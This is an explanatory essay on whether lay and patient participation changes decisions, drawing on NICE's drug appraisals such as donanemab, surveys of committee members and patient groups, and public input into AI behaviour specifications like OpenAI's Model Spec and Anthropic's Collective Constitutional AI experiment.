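# Does lay participation change decisions about what AI systems should value and do?

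## How patients and the public take part in health and AI decisions

Lay participation means taking part in a decision without working in the field or for the body that decides. For over twenty years, public bodies have invited patients into health technology appraisal, the process of judging whether a treatment deserves public money, and researchers have studied the results. More recently, AI companies have begun to ask members of the public how AI systems should behave, and people dispute whether the answers have changed anything.

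Much of the argument about that record concerns who speaks, at what stage, and whether they have left the room by the time the committee decides. England's appraisal body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), was set up in 1999. The National Health Service (NHS) is legally required to fund treatments that NICE recommends, normally within three months, according to NICE's appraisal manual (NICE, 2022, last updated March 2026). NICE reports that 84 per cent of its recommendations are positive.

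### What the committee weighs

An appraisal committee compares health gained with money spent. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent. Four years at 60 per cent of full health count as 2.4 QALYs. If a new drug raises a patient's health to 70 per cent for those four years, the total becomes 2.8, a gain of 0.4. If the drug also costs £12,000 more than existing care, the cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs, or £12,000 / 0.4 = £30,000 per QALY.

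Whether £30,000 per QALY is acceptable depends on what else the money could buy. The NHS has a fixed budget, so a new drug displaces other care. A £12,000 drug that produces 0.4 QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY. If other care produces one QALY for every £25,000, the same money would have produced 0.48 QALYs, so buying the drug leaves the population 0.08 QALYs worse off. If other care costs £35,000 per QALY, buying the drug leaves the population about 0.06 QALYs better off. Nobody knows the true figure, so NICE uses a range, which it raised in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY.

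The committee has no automatic cut-off. Below £25,000 it normally recommends a treatment if it trusts the figures. Between £25,000 and £35,000 it must also consider how uncertain the ratio is, what benefits the QALY doesn't capture and how the treatment affects health inequalities. The further the ratio rises above £35,000, the stronger the case the committee needs. Patients' accounts are most obviously relevant to the benefits the QALY doesn't capture, so they can influence the decision most when the ratio is near or within the £25,000 to £35,000 range.

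### Who takes part, and who votes

Laura Norburn and Lizzie Thomas, who work at NICE, set out the roles in *Expertise, experience, and excellence* (2021). The main division is between people who give evidence and people who decide.

| Who | What they contribute | Vote on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and carer organisations | Comments on the scope, written evidence, nominations of experts, comments on a draft, appeals | No |
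| Patient experts, usually two at most | A written statement and answers to the committee's questions | No; they leave before the decision |
| Lay committee members, at least two per committee | A general view across many treatments | Yes |
| Members of the public | Comments on a published draft | No |

Patient organisations and patient experts advise NICE committees, which may set aside what they say. Lay members share in the decision, but a committee can have up to 25 voting members, so two lay members cannot decide the outcome on their own. Committees normally work by consensus and seldom vote, and the minutes note any vote. Lay members influence decisions mostly through discussion, and since 2008 NICE has tried to strengthen that influence by making one of them the "lay lead", who concentrates on the patient evidence and helps to present the topic.

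Patients have a larger role than usual in some evaluations and a smaller one in others. Norburn and Thomas report that, for diagnostic tests, a patient or carer who knows the condition joins the committee for that one topic and has a full vote. In the streamlined process now used for some simpler appraisals, a few committee members decide without a formal meeting, and NICE does not routinely invite patient experts.

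### The appraisal of donanemab

Donanemab is an Eli Lilly drug that clears amyloid protein from the brain and slows decline in early Alzheimer's disease. Its appraisal has gone through every stage of the procedure, some of them several times.

An appraisal begins with a scope, which defines the patients covered, the existing care used for comparison, and the outcomes used to judge the treatment. NICE consults on a draft scope, and patient organisations can comment or attend a workshop. The choice of outcome can greatly change the result. In Lilly's main trial, donanemab delayed the disease by 5.4 months on one rating scale and by 1.4 months on another. Switching from the first scale to the second raised the company's own cost-effectiveness ratio from £19,736 to £34,074 per QALY.

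Those figures come from NICE's *Donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2024), the slides for the first committee meeting. The evidence stage was over by then. Lilly had submitted its trials and an economic model, and an academic group in Southampton had reviewed them. Alzheimer's Society, Alzheimer's Research UK and Dementia UK had sent in accounts from patients and carers. Some of this material came from surveys about a similar drug, lecanemab. The slides mention one patient who was taking donanemab, in a trial extension.

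The committee met on 3 July 2024. Three slides presented the patients' and carers' views. One carer had written, "I feel stressed every waking minute." Another slide ranked the open questions by their likely effect on the ratio, with a small effect for the figures on patients' quality of life and a large one for those on carers' quality of life. At such meetings, patient experts answer questions in a public session alongside clinicians and the company. The committee then agrees its recommendation in private, with only NICE's staff present.

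If the committee does not recommend a treatment outright, NICE normally publishes the preliminary recommendation as draft guidance, and stakeholders have 28 days to comment before the committee meets again. Donanemab went through this process twice. NICE issued the second draft in February 2025 and lists Lilly, two patient charities, three professional or academic bodies and two people who commented through the website among those who replied. Lilly also revised its discount scheme before the third meeting.

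NICE published the final draft, *Donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, in June 2025. The committee recorded the patient experts' warning against general assumptions about people with Alzheimer's disease, and carers' descriptions of stress and desperation. It accepted that the disease is debilitating and that families bear a substantial burden. It still rejected the drug because the benefit was relatively small, infusions and monitoring were expensive, and the most plausible cost-effectiveness ratio was far above the acceptable range.

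Companies and patient groups could appeal on the grounds that NICE had acted unfairly or exceeded its powers, or that its recommendation was unreasonable given the evidence. A five-person panel, including one lay representative, heard Lilly's appeal on 14 January 2026. In March, Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026) reported that the panels for the two drugs had upheld several of the manufacturers' grounds. NICE opened a new consultation on 31 March. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026) reported that, as of late July, Lilly had not yet accepted the committee's assumptions as a basis for price talks.

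### Patients and citizens

Patients and members of the public contribute differently, though the same person can be both. Patients know what it is like to live with a condition and its treatment, while citizens have views on how a service that everyone pays for should fairly divide its money among people with different illnesses. Facey (2019), in *As health technology assessment evolves so must its approach to patient involvement*, applies the term "patient" to carers and representatives of patient groups as well as to people with the condition, but warns that their perspectives differ.

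The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) depends on the distinction between patients and the public. Patients describe their health, usually on a standard questionnaire called EQ-5D, which covers areas such as pain, mobility and anxiety. A representative sample of the UK public values each state of health by choosing between alternatives. In one common method, the time trade-off, someone who considers ten years in a given state as good as seven years in full health has valued that state at 0.7. So when a patient reports that she can no longer dress herself, the weight given to that loss comes from other people, most of whom do not have her condition.

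QALYs leave out any experience that the EQ-5D questionnaire does not measure. This became a point of dispute in the donanemab appeal. Lilly had submitted a study that asked people to value written descriptions of carers' lives. The committee preferred not to rely on it, partly because the descriptions included things it did not count as health, such as lost time and irritation. Lilly's lawyer called the distinction artificial. In NICE's *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026), the panel dismissed the complaint, holding that health-related quality of life means what EQ-5D measures. The committee could hear about a carer's lost job and take it seriously, but the loss itself would not count in the QALYs.

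Changing that would mean changing the rules of valuation, which is a question for citizens more than for patients. NICE has put such questions to its Citizens Council, a panel of the public. Lay committee members have a mix of both roles, because NICE asks them for patient, carer and public perspectives. A finding about "lay influence" on a committee may therefore concern what members contributed as patients or as citizens.

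### Behaviour specifications

AI developers make their own value choices when they write a behaviour specification, a document that states how their models should behave. Examples include Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how its staff write and use the Model Spec.

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority to settle conflicts between OpenAI, the developer of an app and the user. Some rules are fixed, so no user can unlock help with making a bomb. Others are defaults that a user can change, so a model that normally avoids abuse may still "roast" someone who asks for it. The Spec also includes short examples of borderline cases. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write it, and demanding an ethical justification first counts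 as a violation. Many people would decide that case differently, and the main reason for asking people outside the company is that technical skill can't settle such questions.

To change what a model does, a suggestion from the public has to get into the developer's behaviour specification, and the model then has to learn to follow it. In the English health system, the law ensures the equivalent second step, but with a behaviour specification it depends on how well the developer trains and tests the model. OpenAI's staff train models towards the behaviour in the specification, using different techniques for different parts of it, and then test them on scenarios that cover as many of its statements as possible. The text is usually up to three months ahead of the models' behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the text, miss rare situations or teach a model something that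 conflicts with it.

OpenAI keeps control over the text. Any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company's departments approves the final version. Outsiders can only advise, by filling in feedback forms, publishing criticism or joining one of the exercises in which OpenAI, like Anthropic, has asked members of the public for their views. OpenAI describes no lay vote on the wording, no fixed period for comment on a draft and no right of appeal.

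### Counterfactual change

Counterfactual change is the difference between the decision a body made and the one it would have made without lay participation. It includes changes short of a reversal, such as when a committee approves a drug for a wider group of patients or sets a different rule for stopping treatment. Nobody can observe what the committee would have decided without patients, because it met only with them present.

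Official documents show when a committee cites patients, but a citation doesn't show that patients influenced the decision. The committee appraising donanemab cited patients and carers at length and still refused the drug. Citations in favourable decisions are harder to interpret. Norburn and Thomas describe the appraisal of vedolizumab, a drug for ulcerative colitis, in which patient experts spoke about their fear of surgery and the committee concluded that avoiding surgery mattered to patients. Perhaps the testimony changed the decision, or perhaps the trials and the price had already settled it and the testimony gave the committee a humane way to explain it. The absence of a citation is also weak evidence that lay participants had no influence, because a lay member can change a colleague's mind in the private session without anyone recording it.

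Evidence that patients influenced a decision is stronger when their input bears on the figures behind it. When NICE assessed gammaCore, a hand-held device for cluster headaches, it surveyed users and received 80 replies. More than half of the respondents had cut down on sumatriptan, a headache drug, and lower use of medicines was a main source of savings in the economic model. This does not prove that the survey changed the decision, because Norburn and Thomas do not report what the committee would have concluded without it.

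Comparing the preliminary recommendation with the final one does not isolate the effect of patient input, because organisations and experts have already given some of that input by the time the committee writes its draft. Other things also change between the two recommendations. For the drug at £30,000 per QALY, the ratio falls to £24,000 if patients persuade the committee that the true gain is 0.5 QALYs rather than 0.4, but also if the company cuts the extra cost from £12,000 to £9,600. Either change may turn a refusal into an approval, and the final guidance may quote the patients in both cases. The standard can change too. NICE applied its higher range to appraisals that were already under way, so a later approval of donanemab would have at least one more possible cause.

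Facey, who has worked with both appraisal bodies and patient organisations, argues that no input is likely to matter when the cost-effectiveness ratio is far above the usual threshold. She also doubts that patient groups need to spend their resources where the clinical and economic case is already good. If she is right, an average over all appraisals will understate how much patients can influence the close ones.

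It is also hard to tell whether public feedback changes decisions about AI. OpenAI reports that many changes to the Model Spec came from public feedback. But its staff also revise the document when testing exposes a fault, when safety policy changes and when new products need new rules, and a user's complaint may describe a fault that an engineer has already found. To show that public feedback made a difference, one would have to know what the next version would have contained without it.

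## Four views of what lay participation achieves

Advocates of patient involvement hold that lay people change decisions because they know things experts don't, and an organisation that gathers public views for AI developers holds a similar view. Critics think most participation is tokenism. Some researchers think patients change how a committee reads its evidence more often than they change its decision. Others think participation shouldn't be judged by whether it changes decisions, either because people deserve a hearing whatever the result, or because a changed decision may harm someone who didn't take part.

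### Lay people know things that experts do not

Insulin glargine, a diabetes drug, is a good example for the advocates. A NICE committee member described the case to Staley and Doherty (*It's not evidence, it's insight*, 2016). In trials, glargine controlled blood sugar no better than conventional insulin, and it cost far more. But patients told the committee about a problem the trials had missed. Conventional insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and people prone to these episodes went to bed afraid that they wouldn't wake up, so they skipped their insulin and their blood sugar ran high. The committee asked for a survey of how common this was and an estimate of its effect on survival. The results convinced the committee that some patients would do better on glargine.

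The patients in this story supplied a fact about behaviour that researchers could check and include in the figures. But the story is one committee member's recollection, and another member called such moments "occasional".

In *Can We Afford to Exclude Patients Throughout Health Technology Assessment?*, the patient advocates Wale, Chandler and colleagues (2022) want patients involved from the choice of topic onwards. Their strongest example comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American appraisal body. A new treatment for sight loss had failed the usual tests of cost-effectiveness. Patients and their families described the difference that even partial sight made at school, at work and in social life. ICER built an alternative economic model that included those benefits, and the treatment offered reasonable long-term value under that model. NICE's appeal panel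 declined to require anything similar for the carers of people with Alzheimer's disease.

In AI, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views for developers and governments, makes the argument from knowledge most directly. A few people decide when to release models and which principles the models should follow, which its *Global Dialogues* calls "a recipe for blind spots, overlooked points of failure, and monoculture". The organisation also turns what people tell it into tests for models. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, it worked with local groups to test chatbots on practical civic questions. Most of the chatbots gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the testers supplied the local context. A developer in California could easily have missed this problem. *Democracy and AI*, the organisation's review of its work in 2025, says such tests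 "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning", but it names no release that changed as a result.

An experiment that the project ran with Anthropic comes closer to showing a counterfactual change. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compares two models trained to differ only in their constitutions. Anthropic had written one constitution, and the researchers assembled the other from statements by about 1,000 US adults. About half the ideas in the two texts overlapped, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Health researchers can almost never make such a controlled comparison. But both were research models, so the experiment can't show whether the public changed a product.

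### The institution keeps the agenda and the final say

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and came to think that most of what officials called participation was a ritual. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she defined participation as citizen power and ranked what she had seen on eight rungs by how much of the decision citizens controlled.

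| Rung | What happens | An example from Arnstein |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run a programme and its policy | A Harlem council with a local board managed a metal foundry and planned supermarkets |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation held 11 of 21 seats and prepared the plan |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate, and neither side can change the ground rules alone | Philadelphia residents won 5 of 11 seats, money for their own staff and a right to review every plan |
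| 5. Placation | Citizens advise or hold a few seats, and officials can overrule or outvote them | Officials put a few hand-picked poor residents on a public board |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | Attitude surveys and public hearings |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain, and citizens can't negotiate | Providence officials gave a technical account of why four of six playgrounds would go to the white district |
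| 2. Therapy | Officials treat a grievance as a fault in the person who has it | A father complained that a hospital had sent his dying baby home, and a local agency invited him to child-care sessions |
| 1. Manipulation | Citizens lend their names to someone else's plan | Residents signed for a service centre without learning that it would only refer them to the same old agencies |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. By her definitions, NICE's patient experts and people who fill in OpenAI's feedback form are on the consultation rung. NICE's lay members have full votes, but the other members outnumber them so heavily that their position looks a lot like placation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many AI initiatives on these middle rungs, because user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency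 reports give nobody an enforceable right to influence the system.

Arnstein thought consultation could sometimes be useful. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed lessons in being better consumers. The residents explained that the storekeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else in the neighbourhood would do. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents changed this plan, but the next group of planners might not listen. Arnstein considered consultation token because it gave residents no assurance that planners would. A critic who follows her can therefore accept that consultation changes a fair number of decisions and still call it token. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those the residents got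 it by making angry demands.

Quennell (2003), in *Getting a word in edgeways?*, found similar doubts among the patient groups that took part in NICE's first appraisals. One problem was what NICE counted as evidence. Trials of Alzheimer's drugs measured things like memory, while patients and carers also valued mood, confidence and social skills. Reviewers described the benefit of riluzole, a drug for motor neurone disease, as "modest" because it postponed death by a few months at best, but families disagreed. The groups also complained that NICE gave them no feedback, so they couldn't tell whether their submissions had made any difference. NICE told a parliamentary committee that evidence from two of the charities had significantly affected its decisions, but Quennell thought it still had to demonstrate this.

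NICE has since opened more of the procedure to patients. But after observing nine meetings on three drugs, Hashem, Calnan and Brown concluded in *Decision making in NICE single technological appraisals* (2017) that the process could undermine the evidence NICE collected from patients.

Critics of AI companies express the same suspicion with the word "participation-washing". Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that ordinary people already take part in machine learning, mostly without being asked. A person who sorts photographs to prove to a website that she is human is also labelling data. Sloane and colleagues count this as work and want companies to ask for consent and offer pay. They are also wary of short consultations. Some cities, for example, require a public workshop before they approve a building project, but the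 experts can hold the workshop and ignore what people say.

They would prefer a long partnership with the people a system affects, but they doubt that a company can afford one. A software product makes money by spreading to new places at little extra cost, while a partnership costs money again in each place. If they are right, even a company with excellent intentions would drift back to surveys.

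Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, are more favourable to participation, and most of them worked at Google or DeepMind when they wrote. They worry about who benefits from it. They describe an online community of more than 400 people that built translation benchmarks for 39 African languages, with public agendas that members voted on. Members had a great deal of power over the project but much less over the shared results, which companies could use to improve their own products. By contrast, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then kept the recordings from companies. Birhane and colleagues add that exercises run by private bodies "cannot stand in for democratic politics", which would apply even to a company that did everything its participants asked.

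### Lay people change how a committee reads the evidence

Much patient testimony gives economists no new facts they can use. An eye trial reports that patients can read more letters on a chart, and the patients explain that they can now see well enough to drive, and so go back to work. A psoriasis trial reports how much of the affected skin has cleared, but patients say they care more about whether the remaining patches are visible or lie over a joint.

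Staley and Doherty think committees are wrong to weigh such statements against trial results as if the statements were weak data. They call the statements "insight", which is subjective and often emotional, and is useful because it challenges the assumptions committee members made when they read the numbers.

Patient testimony might often change how a committee interprets the evidence but rarely change its decision, even if the committee takes patients seriously, because its estimate of a drug's benefit can rise substantially without making the drug cost-effective. Suppose a drug costs an extra £12,000 and the committee believes it adds 0.2 QALYs, which gives a ratio of £60,000 per QALY. If patients persuade the committee that the gain is 0.3 QALYs, the ratio falls to £40,000, which is still above NICE's usual range, so the drug may well be rejected anyway. If the ratio had started at £45,000,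 the same 50% increase in estimated benefit would have lowered it to £30,000, where approval becomes a real possibility.

Lopez Gousset, Silveira Silva and colleagues (2024), in *The three-domain impact framework for characterizing impact of patient involvement*, collected 24 first-hand accounts from patient representatives, appraisal bodies and companies in several countries. In 19, patients had helped the committee interpret its data. Ten mentioned some direct effect on the recommendation, such as a changed verdict or support for an appeal, and four reported no clear effect.

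The order fits the theory, but the proportions probably mean little. The respondents came through the network of a patient-involvement group, and people with successes to report are more likely to write in. They were also reporting what they believed had happened. One patient representative wondered about the group's own work, "would it have made any difference to the appraisal outcome?" Surveys of committee members and the records of decisions in Brazil and Scotland are less selective.

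The nearest equivalent in AI is using public opinion to grade models. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, describes treating people's views as "ground truth for model evaluations". In one such exercise, the project asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what would count as political bias in a chatbot. The process produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the replies. A developer that runs this test may come to view its model differently but still release it unchanged.

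### A changed verdict is the wrong thing to count

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, began in the early 1990s by studying how American health organisations decided what not to pay for, as Sabin recalled in *Accountability for Reasonableness in Tanzania* (2007). They thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about the principles of rationing, but might agree on a fair way to decide. They called their proposal "accountability for reasonableness", and returned to it in Daniels and Sabin (2008), *Accountability for reasonableness*. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, sets out its four conditions:

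- Publicity: the body publishes its decisions and its grounds for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would agree that those grounds are relevant.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the body can revise it.
- Enforcement: something makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

NICE explicitly adopted this framework in an earlier statement of its values. If NICE refuses donanemab again, families will be no better off, but on Daniels and Sabin's account, the appraisal's published grounds and successful appeal will give them more reason to accept the refusal as legitimate. Similarly, few people take courts' conviction rates as proof that hearing the defendants was pointless.

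Lay people matter here mainly because of the relevance condition. A committee that hears only from doctors and economists is unlikely to hear every relevant reason. Wale and colleagues go further and call participation a patient's right. One patient representative told Lopez Gousset and colleagues that attending a hearing had changed the representative's feelings about the decision process. Arnstein would have been suspicious of that, because helping people feel better about a decision they can't alter is close to what she meant by therapy.

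The four conditions also leave much undecided. *The ethical canary* reports the criticism that "relevance" is indeterminate. In the donanemab appeal, for example, Lilly and NICE disagreed about whether a carer's lost time was a relevant loss. *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness* argues that the conditions are too weak to give the losers a reason to abide by the result. Charlton found that NICE had fallen short of the publicity condition by its own standard. NICE's 2020 statement of principles left out or barely mentioned several rules its committees were then using, including a higher cost limit for treatments at the end of life.

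*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) similarly argues that people need a way to raise problems together once an AI system is in use, because citizens keep a government legitimate partly by objecting to what it is doing now and by withdrawing their consent. Most research on "democratic" AI instead asks how the public might shape a specification or a training objective before release. OpenAI meets part of the publicity condition by publishing its Model Spec, but does poorly on appeals because it describes no right to appeal.

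Concern for absent people is a much less comfortable reason for not counting verdicts. Charlton describes how NICE came to accept up to £50,000 per QALY for some end-of-life treatments, and £100,000 or more for some treatments of very rare conditions. If other care produces one QALY for every £25,000, a treatment costing £50,000 per QALY displaces two QALYs for each one it provides. Nobody can identify the patients who go without that other care, and they never know what they lost, so no charity speaks for them at the meeting. Charlton argues that the treatments NICE recommends are increasingly likely to displace more health than they deliver.

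Charlton criticises NICE's rules, but the same arithmetic applies to testimony. If a committee approves a drug at £50,000 per QALY because of moving testimony, lay participation has changed the decision and may have left the population in worse health. This would still count as a success in a study that measured only how many decisions changed.

AI developers' exercises also leave people out, though they don't share out a fixed stock of QALYs. Birhane and colleagues note that the people missing from participatory projects are typically the worst-off, who may read poorly, lack time or not know the right people. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who had no familiarity with generative AI, because their pilots without the screen had produced poor data, but chatbots will affect those people too. Huang and colleagues tried to protect minorities by favouring statements that different opinion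 groups all accepted, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the result as "a kind of rule by the majority".

### The disputed questions

Five questions separate these positions.

1. Do verdicts differ when lay people take part? Frequent changes would support the advocates. Rare ones would suit both the critics who see tokenism and the researchers who see changed readings, so a count of verdicts can't decide between those two. Daniels and Sabin's argument survives either result.

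2. Do the rules differ? Patients can lose a case and still alter how a body judges the next one, for instance by getting it to count a benefit that its models had ignored. This matters even more in AI, where one line of a behaviour specification may govern millions of conversations.

3. Does formal power matter? Philadelphia's residents had a veto and Denver's had planners who happened to listen, and both groups changed a plan. People who put their faith in lay knowledge expect a good point to succeed without a vote. Arnstein expected officials to ignore it whenever it became inconvenient. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports the same disagreement among AI researchers, often unstated, over whether participants should have real agency or only supply input to a process that designers control. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), AI governance frameworks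 rarely include any mechanism that ties a community's input to a change in the system.

4. Does the method of asking fix the answer? Surveys in Arnstein's day kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the mothers didn't know what else they could have asked for, and Arnstein suspected that free health insurance would have pushed playgrounds down the list. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start their exercise off and removed some that participants sent in, such as one that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. If choices like these settle the outcome, a change in the final text may tell us more about the organisers than about the public.

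5. Does the health evidence apply to AI? A patient knows an illness from the inside, and the committee issues a public verdict on one treatment at a time. Someone who tells a company how a chatbot should discuss politics may have no comparable knowledge, and there may be no separate verdict for a researcher to count. If those differences are large enough, twenty years of research on appraisal bodies can neither vindicate the AI exercises nor discredit them.

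## What committee members and patients report

When asked whether patients change decisions, committee members usually say that patients helped them understand the evidence. A small minority say that patients changed a recommendation. Patients are often unsure whether they had any effect.

### NICE's survey of its own committees

Livingstone, Verdiel and colleagues, who all worked at NICE, surveyed two of its committees between 2015 and 2019 for *Evaluation of the impact of patient input in health technology assessments* (2021). One committee appraises treatments for very rare diseases and considers both benefit and cost. The other assesses interventional procedures, such as implanting a defibrillator, and considers only whether they are safe and effective. The survey covered ten appraisals of rare-disease treatments and 26 of procedures.

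The committee for rare-disease treatments received written evidence from patient organisations, and patient experts wrote statements and spoke at the meeting. The committee for procedures mainly read questionnaires from people who had undergone them. It had ten questionnaires per procedure on average, but sometimes only one.

Committee members rated the impact of lay participation on a five-point scale. For the first four rare-disease appraisals, they gave their ratings from memory, in some cases two years later, and only about half replied. After that, NICE handed out the rating form at the end of each discussion and collected it before the next item, which raised the response rate to 94%. For procedures, NICE's technical staff also filled in the form.

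| Impact of patient input | Rare-disease treatments (87 responses) | Procedures (440 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 154 (35%) |
| Very little | 7 (8%) | 108 (25%) |
| Some | 22 (25%) | 97 (22%) |
| Moderate | 47 (54%) | 61 (14%) |
| Significant | 11 (13%) | 20 (5%) |

The paper's abstract gives 96 responses for rare-disease treatments, but the responses listed for the ten appraisals add up to 87. The text says at one point that 60% of respondents saw no impact on procedures, but that figure combines the 35% who saw none with the 25% who saw very little. There were also far fewer respondents than responses, because the same members filled in a new form for each topic.

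Patients could have an impact on this scale without changing the decision, so the form also asked what kind of impact they had. NICE used the final version of these questions for 19 of the 26 procedure topics and received 307 responses. Respondents agreed in 44% of these that patients had helped the committee interpret other evidence, and in 30% that patients had supplied new evidence. They agreed in only 16% that patients had changed the guidance, most often explaining that the committee had added a comment to it. In 7%, or 20 responses, they agreed that patients had changed the recommendation itself.

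This 7% is a share of forms and can't be read as a share of recommendations, because each procedure produced about 16 forms. Most of the 20 could have come from one procedure, if patients changed a single recommendation and everyone present noticed. If the 20 were scattered across many procedures, then most people present disagreed with the colleague who thought the recommendation had changed.

In the first four appraisals of rare-disease treatments, NICE asked whether patients had significantly affected the committee's recommendations. Four of 21 respondents said yes, although 15 of the 21 had rated the overall impact as moderate or significant. Some of the 17 who said no may have seen a smaller effect. NICE then replaced this question with one about whether patients had helped to clarify the QALYs and cost-effectiveness ratios. Of 66 respondents, 26 said yes, 30 said no and ten didn't know.

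The appraisal of Strimvelis, a gene therapy for a rare immune disorder, shows how patients could affect those figures. NICE normally discounts future health by 3.5% a year relative to present health, but it can use 1.5% for a treatment that restores people to full or nearly full health. A QALY gained in 30 years' time counts as 1 / 1.035³⁰ = 0.36 at the higher rate and 1 / 1.015³⁰ = 0.64 at the lower one, so the choice matters a great deal for a child who may live for decades. Respondents said that patients' and clinicians' accounts of life after treatment helped the committee judge whether the lower rate should apply.

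Patients can also make a committee more cautious. Patients described long-term complications of repairing vaginal prolapse with surgical mesh, and one respondent noted a higher complication rate than in the published studies. The committee added a comment to the guidance, and another respondent wrote that it had "made significant changes".

Livingstone and colleagues give three possible reasons why patients seemed to matter more for rare diseases: the committee considers more than safety and efficacy, patients take part more fully, and there is less published research to rely on. The survey can't distinguish between these reasons, and it gives no good reason to think that patients in the two programmes differed in how often they supplied new evidence. The paper contrasts 30% for procedures with 17% for rare-disease treatments, but the 17% is a share of all the boxes ticked, and respondents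 could tick several. As a share of respondents, it is 25 out of 87, or 29%.

### What happens in the meeting

Staley and Doherty interviewed nine of the 13 members of one NICE committee in early 2014. NICE had commissioned them to study written patient statements, but some members, when describing the moments that had affected them, recalled things patients had said aloud. One patient had told the committee that she stopped taking her drug for a couple of days because the diarrhoea would have kept her from the meeting. The company's papers had listed gastrointestinal problems as a side effect, with a percentage, but the member who recalled her remark had not realised how much these problems mattered.

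Respondents to the rare-disease survey also found in-person testimony more powerful than the written submission. This may partly explain why they gave higher ratings than the procedures committee, which mostly read questionnaires.

Hashem and colleagues' study is especially useful because it does not rely only on what people said afterwards. Between 2012 and 2014, the researchers observed both the public and private parts of meetings. They also interviewed 41 people, including 23 committee members and three patient experts. In one appraisal, the chair told the public session that the committee particularly valued the lay experts. In private, the chair did not think the drug was innovative, but still wanted to mention that a charity had called it "ground breaking", so that nobody could accuse the committee of ignoring patients.

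Remarks like that are a problem for researchers who code published guidance. *How are patient inputs considered in HTA*, for example, analysed NICE's ultra-rare disease appraisals and found about half of patients' themes in the final documents.

But Hashem and colleagues also saw a chair propose being more flexible about accepting a company's model of quality of life, which the committee had doubted, because a patient expert had argued so compellingly. A model that assumes larger gains in quality of life can lower the cost-effectiveness ratio, so testimony could plausibly change a decision this way. Hashem and colleagues suspected that price limited patients' influence. One of the three drugs was far too expensive, and patients had little part in the discussion of it. The ratios for the other two were more uncertain, which may have given patients more influence.

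Two of the three patient experts felt superfluous. One said that someone had interrupted her and that the committee hardly needed patients there. The other had come back for a second meeting, where she got few questions and didn't think she had added anything. The third thought the committee had listened to her.

### What patients and their organisations say

Patient groups still report similar doubts. In October 2025, the Specialised Healthcare Alliance's *Strengthening the patient voice in NICE’s decision-making* presented six interviews and a survey of groups for people with rare conditions. Of 11 respondents, five felt NICE had listened to their views, five were unsure and one felt it had not. One group said its submission "goes into a black hole". Another thought its evidence had made the condition more real to the committee but had done little to turn a refusal into an approval.

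Even when groups got the decision they wanted, they were unsure whether their evidence had contributed, because nobody told them. Quennell heard the same complaint about NICE's first appraisals, more than twenty years earlier. The problem also occurs outside England. In *Patient advocate perspectives on involvement in HTA*, an international survey, one advocate described patient involvement as "ticking a box", and Scottish advocates said the weight given to their input was unclear.

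NICE's own exit surveys are much more positive. According to NICE (2025), 85% of 60 patient experts rated their overall experience as good or excellent in 2024/25, down from 91% of 47 the year before. Among lay committee members, the share fell from 95% of 20 to 79% of 19, but this is a change from 19 people to 15 and may not mean much. These surveys measure how people felt about working with NICE, and a patient can have a good experience without influencing the decision.

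The 24 first-hand accounts that Lopez Gousset and colleagues collected are more positive about influence. Ten mention an effect on the recommendation. One patient representative said that patient participation had persuaded an appraisal body to keep paying for a treatment after it had first recommended stopping. Another said that patients had helped convince an appeal panel that a treatment's benefit was not "small".

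These accounts came from 12 patient representatives, 11 people at appraisal bodies or doing research for them, and two people in industry, one of whom wrote jointly with an appraisal body. Two of the accounts repeat comments about Strimvelis and patisiran (a drug for a rare nerve disease) from NICE's survey almost word for word, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

*Stories of Patient Involvement Impact in Health Technology Assessments* (Single, Facey and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed claim of a changed decision. NICE was appraising a family of drugs for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The National Ankylosing Spondylitis Society surveyed its members and sent NICE the results from 608 of them. In its draft, NICE still rejected one of the drugs, infliximab, and also rejected giving patients a second drug from the family if the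 first had failed or stopped working.

During the 20-day comment period, the society ran another survey for eight days. It asked members who had switched drugs why they switched and whether it had helped, and got 858 replies. The society also identified people who might need infliximab because they couldn't inject themselves, such as those with memory loss, poor dexterity or a fear of needles. NICE reversed both negative recommendations, and its final guidance repeated the point about who might benefit from infliximab.

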